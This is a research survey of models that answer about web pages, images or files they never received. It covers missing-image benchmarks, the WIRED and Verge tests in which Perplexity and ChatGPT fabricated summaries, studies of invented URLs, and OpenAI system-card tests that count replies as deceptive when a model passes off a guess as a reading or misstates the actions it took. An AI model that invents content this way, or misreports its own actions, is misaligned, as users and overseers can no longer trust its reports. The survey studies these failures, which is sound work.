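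A model can recognize that a page is too new only if it has the page's date and a correct estimate of its own training cutoff. Models are often wrong about their cutoff, and gpt-oss-120b was off by about two years from the measured date. ChatGPT refused one of Willison's URLs because it treated a month that had already begun as the future. But training can make models abstain on recent events. GPT-4o declined 99% of such questions, while Gemma 3 4B attempted most of them.

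Many questions contain no date to prompt such caution. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, in effect, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. That figure became the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

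## Benchmarks with the image or passage withheld: how often guesses are right

No good figure exists for how accurately models summarize pages they haven't read, but researchers have measured something close. They take a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers) about images or passages, remove the images or passages, and mark the answers as usual. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) gave models only the question or only the passage from several reading tests, and the models often did surprisingly well.

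### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested four models that accept images as well as text: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three benchmarks are medical (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on clinical questions), and three are general (MMMU-Pro on academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME on videos). The instructions, which were the same both times, referred to an image and, in most of the tests, required the model to choose an answer.

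On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images. For three models and three benchmarks, the researchers also published how many questions each model answered correctly without images. The table gives these counts as percentages, each followed by the same model's score with images.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
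| MMMU-Pro | 45%, 81% | 50%, 68% | 48%, 76% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 38%, 78% | 49%, 66% | 44%, 66% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | 32%, 69% | 45%, 64% | 44%, 62% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on all three tests with images and lowest on all three without them. Its MicroVQA results also conflict with the paper's claim that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than it gained from the images. It scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them. These figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

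For three quarters of the questions in this study, at least one of the three models gave the right answer without seeing any images. No single model in the table got more than 50% right. If three programs guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports the three-quarters figure in words that could suggest a single model achieved it.

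### Correcting for chance

A score of 45% means little without the score that random guessing would get. Let *s* be the model's score and *c* the chance score. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

s = k + (1 − k)c,

and solving for *k* gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

On a hypothetical test with four options per question, a model that scores 45% without the images has a corrected score of (0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 27%. A model would score 45% if it could answer 27% of the questions and guessed at random on the other 73%, because a quarter of those guesses, or 18% of the test, would be right.

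The corrected score can overstate how many answers a model knows, because partial knowledge also raises it. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score 50%. The formula would correct this to 33%, although the model didn't know any of the answers.

On MicroVQA, the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 44% to 30% without images and from 62% to 52% with them. Because the score without images drops more, the share of accuracy that GPT-5.1 keeps without images falls from 71% to 57%. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share falls from 47% to 25%. Asadi and colleagues report an average share of 70–80% without this correction. The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, where every answer is yes or no. A model that is right 75% of the time with images could guess at random without them and still keep two thirds of its accuracy.

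So the headline figure overstates how much the models could work out from the text. Even after the correction, all three models scored clearly above chance on all three tests.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

In the main experiment, the researchers did not tell the models that the image was missing. They then repeated three of the tests with GPT-5.1, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and its reasons. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

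Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when given the notice, but otherwise behaves as if an image were there and uses patterns it would leave unused with the notice. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found signals inside two open models that fit a roughly similar split. But the guessing result comes from a single model, GPT-5.1, and the added sentences contradicted its remaining instructions, which still told it to answer from the image. That contradiction alone might have lowered its score.

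If the result holds up, GPT-5.1 was right more often when it answered as if it could see an image than when it treated its answers as guesses. A user who judged it only by accuracy would then prefer the less honest answers.

The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions about images and sent them to models without the images or further instructions, to see how often the models would admit that an image was missing. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage, which is one kind of fabricated summary. When they added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Deg's instruction to rely strictly on the page's contents had the same flaw.

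The models reported the problem more often in their makers' consumer apps than through developer interfaces. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the apps' rates close to those of the developer interfaces. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software still reports an attachment.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models, in tests that included blank and unrelated images. Like OpenAI's missing-image test, these rates measure how often models attempt an answer, not how often the answer is right. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training cut the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, but the trained models also declined some questions about images they did have.

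### Choosing an answer without the question

Models can beat chance even without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than a program that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

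Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a test of school science, where random guessing gets about 25%. Its score is 41% after correcting for guessing.

One ARC question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, meaning one that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

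The models also often tried to work out the missing question from the options and then answered it. When they did this on ARC, their question matched the original in meaning in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. These figures come from the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they reached their answers, though it passed three standard checks.

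Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version with ten. Corrected for random guessing, the scores are 19% and 34%. A language model generated the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which seems to have made them easier to tell apart from the right ones.

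The same method scored 51% on MMMU-Pro without the image or the question. Chandak and colleagues count ten options per question in MMMU-Pro, but Asadi and colleagues count four, so the chance score for MMMU-Pro in the table above may be too high.

### Why guesses beat chance

Some of the accuracy comes from the wording of the questions. One of the Stanford prompts was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A model can infer from this that a bone is broken, probably a rib. Wrong options that are easy to rule out also help. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022), models answered some questions without the passage partly because they could rule out several options from the question alone.

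The options can also hint at the answer, such as when only one of the objects listed doesn't belong in a kitchen. In the 2024 experiment, the models did best on HellaSwag, a test in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. A model may be able to pick the human-written answer without seeing the question.

Another source of correct guesses is the base rate, which is how common an answer is before anyone looks at the case. If 60% of the answers in a yes-or-no test were "no", a model that always said "no" would score 60%. In medicine, some findings are far more common than others in patients of a given age with given symptoms. But a model's guesses may not match the real frequencies. When the Stanford researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, it named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma,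 much more often than it reported a normal result.

The researchers also showed how well a model can guess by combining wording, option patterns and base rates. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading models they compared it with, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. But it had trained on questions of exactly the same kind, which a model answering a user's question about a web page has not done.

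Finally, a model may have seen the test itself in training, since most benchmarks are public. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about them. But prior exposure doesn't explain every above-chance score. Balepur and colleagues gave their 2024 models the question with four blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores barely rose above the baseline.

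### News questions with and without the article

Of these tests, the one most like asking about a web page uses news articles. For *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write four-option questions about articles from the previous 24 hours. On 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025, GPT-4o scored 60% without the article and 97% with it. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to 47% and 95%. The smallest Llama model scored 27% without the article, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

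GPT-4o couldn't have seen these articles in training, but news stories often run for months, and a model trained on the start of one can make a good guess about what happens next. Some questions also had little to do with the news, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born and which streaming service shows *Severance*. In a check of 200 questions from a later set, only 66% were both clear and impossible to answer from older knowledge.

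People did much worse at guessing. Four doctoral students answered 100 of the questions before reading the articles and got 10 right. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because they could answer "I do not know".

The 60% therefore indicates how much a capable model can infer about an article it hasn't read. It does not mean that 60% of the claims in a summary would be true, because every question included the right answer among its options and GPT-4o only had to recognize it.

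### Questions without options

Suppose a test writer asks how much money the council in the bike-lane example approved, and offers four amounts. A model that knows nothing about the council will be right 25% of the time, and one that knows roughly what bike lanes cost may do better. A user who asks the same question in a chat offers no amounts, and so many are plausible that the chance of a random guess being right is close to zero. The same is true for the name of an objector or the wording of a quotation. When *c* is close to zero, the correction changes almost nothing, and nearly every correct answer must come from memory, the prompt or a well-informed guess.

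The Stanford study also asked models open-ended questions about missing images. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Three models asked about an astronomical photograph answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Each answer would have been a reasonable option in a multiple-choice test, but would almost certainly have been wrong as an answer to an open question about a real picture.

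Several text experiments give a rough idea of how often open answers are right. They differ in their material and in how they treat abstention, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | What the models lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *MGAL* (2026) | A long document | Average accuracy of 31%, against 73% with the document |
| *RECON* (2026) | A case file | At least two of three models correct on 11.8% of 1,604 questions |
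| *LastingBench* (2025) | Reference passages | Up to 41% exact matches on an older dataset for the best models |

In *MGAL*, the answers the model got right without the document were mostly well-known facts, such as 2030 as the target year in the fight against malaria. It did worse on details specific to the document. For example, where the text named two obstacles, the model answered that there were "many". The *RECON* models could abstain, and the count leaves out questions that only one of them got right, so their low figure partly reflects caution. *LastingBench* attributes its high figure to memorization. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions depend more closely on the passages, the four Qwen models it lists matched only 7–12% of the answers, compared with 24–28% on the two easier datasets.

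Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, especially for stronger models. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores predicted other performance well only when the models reasoned before seeing the options.

### What this implies for web pages

Some of these advantages carry over when a user asks about a page the model hasn't read. Like a test question, the user's wording and the URL can reveal a lot. The model may also know the background of a running story, and it can rely on base rates, such as that councils pass most budgets put to a vote. These clues are enough to guess the gist of many articles.

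A model answering questions about the details of a new article doesn't get help from answer options, from practice on thousands of questions in the same format, or from possibly having seen the answer key. The news scores from *OKBench* are therefore best read as an upper limit for such questions. Accuracy on names, amounts and quotations is probably far lower, though none of these experiments measured it on web pages.

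Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because they have two options even when the user doesn't list them. If someone pastes the bike-lane URL and asks whether the council approved the money, random guessing would be right half the time, and a model that guesses from the URL's wording will nearly always answer yes. A user who tests the model this way may wrongly conclude that it has read the article.

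## The Verge and WIRED tests, 2024: browsing products that did not read the page

By May 2024 ChatGPT could browse the web, but it still fabricated a summary when Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave it the URL of one of his own articles and asked it to summarize the piece. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) describes the reply, generated by GPT-4o, as entirely invented.

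Willison also found a likely cause in The Verge's robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks automated programs to avoid some or all of its pages. The file barred ChatGPT's browser, which identifies itself as ChatGPT-User, from the whole site. ChatGPT therefore had access to the web but not to this page. Willison argued that it should have said it couldn't open the URL.

Patel had written the article, so he could tell that the summary was wrong. But Willison's account doesn't include a record of the browser's requests. The model may have ignored an error from the browser, or it may never have called the browser.

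### A planted page and a server log

In *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine*, published in the magazine WIRED in June 2024, Mehrotra and Marchman (2024) tested Perplexity, a chatbot that gathers text from the web and passes it to a language model. They created a website containing only the sentence "I am a reporter with WIRED" and asked Perplexity to summarize it. Perplexity wrote a story about a girl named Amelia who follows a trail of glowing mushrooms through a magical forest called Whisper Woods. The server log showed no sign that Perplexity had tried to visit the page.

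A planted page like this makes a strong test because nobody could guess its one sentence from the URL, and the model could not have seen a new page in training. Testers can also use the log to tell whether the model failed to request the page or requested it but failed to use its text.

It is unclear why Perplexity didn't request the page. It had a feature called Writing that generated text "without searching the web", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). A feature like that would explain the empty log, but Mehrotra and Marchman don't say which mode or model they used.

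When the reporters objected to the story about Amelia, Perplexity replied, "I clearly have not actually attempted to read the content at the provided URL". This was true, but Perplexity cited the reporters' description of the log as its reason. The model may have had no other evidence of what the software had done.

Perplexity ignored one page that was open to it, but it did fetch others. When a WIRED reporter asked about a second new website, a server immediately visited the site from an IP address that Perplexity had not disclosed. The developer Robb Knight had barred AI crawlers from a site he worked on, in robots.txt and with a block on the server. Perplexity still gave him "a perfect summary" of a post there, including details he thought it couldn't have guessed.

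Perplexity's interface also showed the chatbot "reading" sources before it answered. Mehrotra and Marchman thought it was instead reconstructing some articles from their URLs and from fragments in search engines. When asked about a WIRED article on police drones, the chatbot said the story ended with a drone following a man who had stolen truck tires. In the article, he had stolen an ax. The chatbot cited a 13-year-old WIRED article about GPS trackers. After further prompts, it falsely claimed WIRED had reported that a particular police officer had stolen a bicycle. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said WIRED's questions reflected a misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the internet work, but he did not dispute the specific findings.

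*Perplexity plagiarizes Wired story about Perplexity* (Roush, 2024) quotes Marchman's account of asking three chatbots about the article after WIRED published it. ChatGPT and Claude guessed at the subject but disclosed that they had no access to the article. Perplexity answered more accurately, with a close 287-word summary. A month earlier, ChatGPT had not warned Patel about its lack of access.

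### Newer tests

A limited search found no repeat of WIRED's test with 2026 products. The nearest equivalent is in *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, which tested whether robots.txt would stop models from describing websites. The researchers used two real homepages and ten websites they set up in 2025, some of them homepages for people who did not exist. Robots.txt never worked on the invented sites. On the real ones, it worked 52.4% of the time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 22.7% of the time with OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

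The researchers counted a block as successful only if the model refused to describe the site, so they would have counted it as failed whether the model read the page or invented a description.

Products with search now answer many questions about current news correctly. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, in which six models answered multiple-choice questions drawn from each day's BBC reports in six languages. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85% and GPT-4o mini 69%. Scores fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the models were not given answer options.

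Failed retrieval was the most common cause of wrong answers, at 38.8%. Another 32.7% came from sources that were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. The answer options did not include "insufficient information", so a model that found nothing had to guess or break the format. The researchers added that option in a second version, in which each question contained a false premise. On that version, GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above chance.

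The scores suggest that a search tool can fail to give a model the facts it needs, and that the model may answer anyway. They don't measure how often a current product would repeat Perplexity's mistake, because these questions did not ask for a summary of a given URL.

### From the request to the answer

A request to summarize a page passes through several steps, and the model may not be able to tell where something went wrong.

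| Step | What can fail | What the model then has |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to fetch | The model makes no tool call, or the user has chosen a mode without search | The user's message, including the URL |
| Sending the request | The URL is wrong, or the site is down | An error, if the software passes it on |
| Checking robots.txt | The site's owner has barred the browser, and the browser obeys | An error, or text from another source |
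| Loading the page | A paywall, a check for bots or a script keeps the article from loading | The opening lines, a notice or a nearly empty page |
| Returning the result | The software shortens the text, or marks a useless page as a success | Incomplete text that may look complete |
| Writing the answer | The model fills the gaps or leaves out the error | Whatever the earlier steps supplied |

Products that have search can still fail to use it. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) discusses a WIRED test about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some products gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen". Without a search, a model has no record of an event that occurred after its knowledge cutoff, and can easily treat the missing record as evidence that the event never happened.

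A robots.txt file cannot stop a program that ignores it. It also applies only to the programs it names, and one company may use several. In Plagiarism Today's *ChatGPT Ignores Robots.txt, Rehashes My Column* (2025), a writer complained that ChatGPT reworked his column although his site barred GPTBot. OpenAI describes a GPTBot ban as a request not to use a site's content for training. His file did not bar ChatGPT-User, the browser that The Verge had named, so the case doesn't show that ChatGPT ignored a rule meant for its browser.

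OpenAI now says that robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. The piece cites TollBit figures for the first half of 2026, in which ChatGPT's page-fetching bot reached forbidden pages on more sites than any other AI bot TollBit tracked. If Patel repeated his test today, ChatGPT might read the article instead of fabricating a summary, but it would have to override the publisher's request to do so.

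TechRadar's *ChatGPT search can't find the real news* describes ChatGPT fabricating sources when outlets such as *The New York Times* blocked its crawlers. The article also describes ChatGPT attributing quotations to the wrong people when it drew on Politico, even though Politico's publisher had a deal with OpenAI.

Software that obeys every rule often fails to load pages, even when it tries more than one method. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), researchers tried to retrieve 396,670 URLs that search-equipped models had cited. Their program opened each page in an automated browser, tried a simpler request if that failed, and retrieved 58.3% of the pages. The most common obstacles were scripts, blocks on automated visitors, and files in formats other than HTML, such as PDFs. Forums failed most often and news sites least often. Commercial products may have better tools or agreements with publishers,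 so the program's 42% failure rate is not an estimate of theirs.

Software can record a failed fetch as a success, which Zhang calls a silent fetch failure. To catch these failures, the researchers had to check for pages that were suspiciously short or contained the usual wording of a bot block. Without such a check, the model may receive a cookie notice and a menu labelled as the article.

The model may also receive another program's summary instead of the page itself. *Traverse* (2026) describes a tool that takes a URL and a question and returns a summary with a success status. If the first attempt to read the page fails, the software may retry or switch to another method without notifying the answering model. If the summarizing program invents a detail, the answering model would receive it as a tool result and could mislead the user by accurately reporting it.

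Models can fail to report a browsing error even when it is obvious. OpenAI later tested for this by giving its models a deliberately broken browser.

### Cached copies and search snippets

Search engines keep cached (stored) copies of pages and show snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. A product that cannot open a page may have access to either. In 2023, Bing's chatbot could use cached copies but had none for the invented Taylor Swift article, so it searched for related pages and said so.

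A snippet often contains the headline and a sentence or two about the article, which may be enough for a brief summary. It seldom contains details such as a vote count or the name of the third person quoted. Relying on snippets could therefore explain why the Perplexity answers WIRED saw had the right subject but some wrong details.

Gemini may also have relied on a search index when it described real homepages but not those of invented people, though *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* covers only two real homepages. Gemini admitted that it could not open one invented person's page, which the researchers had made public. It suggested a paywall or a login requirement as possible causes and added that a general search had found nothing either.

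A cached copy can support a full summary if the page hasn't changed since the search engine stored it. An answer based on a cached copy or a snippet can be honest if it names that source, as in "a search result describes the article as a report on the council's budget".

### Why part of a page can be worse than none

A model can be less likely to abstain when it has some text from a page than when it has none. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer, and insufficient if the necessary information is missing, inconclusive or contradictory.

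The same text can be sufficient for one question but not for another. Suppose a paywall hides all of the bike-lane article except its opening sentence, "The council approved the bike-lane budget on Monday after a heated debate." That sentence is enough to answer what the council decided but not how close the vote was, though a model could easily guess a narrow majority from "heated debate." Sufficient text can also be wrong, as when a cached copy contains a figure that the newspaper has since corrected.

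The researchers gave models questions from three datasets, with and without retrieved passages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, after its labels had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Another automated check classified each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table shows how often three models abstained.

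| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The models abstained less and were more accurate overall, but they also gave wrong answers to many questions whose passages were insufficient. The clearest figures are for Gemma, a smaller Google model. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The questions behind the second figure may have been harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

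Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the context may make a model more confident. A partial passage also supplies names and details that the model can use to build an answer. An empty context has none of these, which may make the model more likely to reply "I don't know."

When answering from insufficient passages, leading models were still right 35–62% of the time. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers. In other cases, they combined a fact from the passage with one learned in training. For a question about an actress's role in the television series *Married... with Children*, the passage named the actress but not the role, so the model had to recall it.

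A blanket rule against answering would therefore also remove many correct answers. The researchers instead combined a model's confidence rating with a separate judgment of whether the context was sufficient, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions it still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

The models date from 2024, and the researchers tested questions rather than summaries. Summaries may be riskier, because a model can write fluently about the part of a cut-off article it has and give no sign that there was more. A question about the vote at least makes it apparent that the vote is missing.

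### Invented addresses for real claims

Models also make the reverse error of inventing a URL for a real claim. A reporter for Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, asked ChatGPT to search for news about the fraud at the German company Wirecard. ChatGPT correctly credited the *Financial Times* with breaking the story. When the reporter asked for the original article, ChatGPT gave a *Financial Times* URL that led to a "page not found" error. The URL had the newspaper's usual form, with a long string of letters and digits. A model can't work out such a string from the article's content, so to get it right, it must copy the string from a search result or recall it exactly.

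Even products built to search can have difficulty finding a source. CJR tested whether eight AI search engines could find the right article, publisher and URL. The engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured the problem on a larger scale by checking URLs in answers that other researchers had already collected from ten systems. The systems had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were models with search, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

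The researchers requested each URL and counted it as dead if the connection failed or the server returned an error, excluding the error code that sites commonly use to turn away bots. They then looked for each dead URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and classed it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. A copy meant that the page had existed and later disappeared. The table shows six of the ten systems.

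| System | URLs checked | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Together, the two deep research agents apparently invented 10.7% of their URLs, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent produced most of the agents' apparently invented URLs, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to URLs it has visited, though they couldn't check this.

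About two thirds of the dead URLs from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, which outdated search results would explain. None of the dead URLs from four other OpenAI models had archived copies, and the researchers suspect that those models generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1's 5.4% amounts to only 18 URLs.

The Wayback Machine does not store the whole web, so Rao and colleagues would count a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before anyone archived it. They call their rates lower bounds, but this error pushes the rates up. Their abstract gives a total of 53,090 URLs for this part of the study, while the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger total probably includes systems they left out of the analysis.

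A second part of the study covers 168,021 URLs that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned in response to questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8.2% of the URLs were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The researchers took the URLs from each response's record of the search tool's sources, not from the text the model wrote. A dead URL may come from an outdated search index, so the 8.2% should not be treated as the rate at which the models invented URLs.

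Software can catch many dead URLs before a user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that checks whether a URL works and whether the archive has a copy, and let them replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of dead URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of URLs, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept returning URLs that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds.

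A working URL doesn't establish that the model read or used the page. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which models produced up to 57% of citations by answering from memory and then attaching a document that seemed to match. The document may well support the claim, in which case a reader who follows the link will find nothing wrong.

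## OpenAI and Anthropic tests with inputs and tools removed, 2025 and 2026

WIRED's reporters needed a server log to find out that Perplexity had not requested their planted page. Developers testing their own models can remove the image, file or tool themselves. They then know what is in the context without needing a log, and can count how often a model describes something that isn't there.

In their system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from tests that remove inputs or tools. The results suggest that training can greatly reduce fabricated answers about missing material, but that the problem can return in a later model.

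### Missing charts and a broken browser

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they reply. In one test, OpenAI removed all the charts from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. A model asked how many lines a missing chart contains can only guess or point out that there is no chart. In another test, the models had to use a web browsing tool that didn't work.

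The table shows the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The last row covers coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took, so a correct guess is deceptive if the model presents it as a reading of the chart. The deception rates therefore measure honesty rather than accuracy, and accuracy can be well above chance even when the images are removed.

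o3 was deceptive less often with a broken browser than with missing charts. One possible reason is that a broken tool can leave an error message in the context, while a missing chart leaves only a question that assumes the chart is there. But the tests used different questions, so the comparison can't settle this.

The improved model still gave deceptive replies about one time in ten when the chart or browser was missing. A user who often uploads files would eventually get such a reply.

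### Training a model to admit failure

OpenAI trains its reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a grader can mistakenly reward an invented answer because it looks right, which makes the model more likely to invent answers. OpenAI considers this one way models can learn to deceive, and had seen o3 make false claims about its own actions.

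For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI added tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. It used three kinds of task:

- coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing hardware or a job too large to finish
- questions that required a tool, with the tool disabled or returning error codes
- requests with something important removed, such as the image a question was about

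This training shifts the reward on questions about a missing image to replies that say the image is missing. An invented answer presumably gets no reward. The model also trains on tasks it can complete, where giving up would get no reward. To do well on both, it has to respond differently depending on whether the material is in the context.

The tests closely resemble this training, since both involve missing images, broken browsing tools and impossible coding tasks. The large improvements therefore don't show that the model will be equally honest about other kinds of missing material.

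Results on factual questions suggest that the effect was limited. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and without web access, o3 answered 54% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 46%. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and had a rate of 40%, which implies that it declined only about 5% of the questions. The improvement on AbstentionBench, an academic test of unanswerable questions, was also smaller than on the missing-chart test.

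One likely reason is that the context shows whether a chart is present, and training can teach the model to respond to that, but the context doesn't show whether the model's memory of a fact is reliable. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini was, however, much more cautious about facts than its predecessor, o4-mini. It declined about half the questions, and its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%.

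### When the answer must be an integer

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking did much worse than GPT-5.1 Thinking on questions with missing charts, especially when the prompt set strict rules for the answer's format.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts removed, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
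| Browsing tool returns an error every time | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributed part of the rise to strict requirements in some prompts, such as "Only output an integer". A model that outputs only an integer can't say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 had to either break the output rule or answer when it was expected to abstain, and it usually followed the rule.

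The results under lenient output rules only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about a third of the time under both strict and lenient rules, while strict rules raised GPT-5.2's rate by about 35 percentage points.

But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Its rate of attempting an answer was 19.9 points higher under lenient rules and 54.5 points higher under strict ones. If the two sets of questions were otherwise similar, more than a third of the rise under strict rules had a cause other than the strictness. GPT-5.2 attempted to answer more than half the questions even when the rules allowed it to say that the chart was missing.

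These figures are not directly comparable with those in the GPT-5 card. In August, OpenAI measured how often replies about missing charts were deceptive, but in December it measured how often the model attempted an answer, although it still labelled the results a deception rate. A reply such as "I can't see a chart, but training curves usually fall, so my guess is that this one does too" attempts an answer without being deceptive. The apparent rise from 9% for gpt-5-thinking to 34% for GPT-5.1 may therefore come partly or entirely from the change in measure.

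The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 does not have this problem, since both results come from the December card.

Strict output rules are common because developers often pass a model's reply straight to another program. Suppose a company uses a model to count the items on scanned invoices, and one scan fails to upload. If the model replies "7", the invented number goes into the company's records and nobody notices. Replying with a sentence would break the output rule but do less harm, because the program may stop with an error, and someone will look into it.

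A developer can avoid the conflict by defining a reply for missing material, such as "null", so the model can abstain without breaking the rule. This may not be enough, since GPT-5 did badly on the BBC news questions with false premises even when "insufficient information" was an option.

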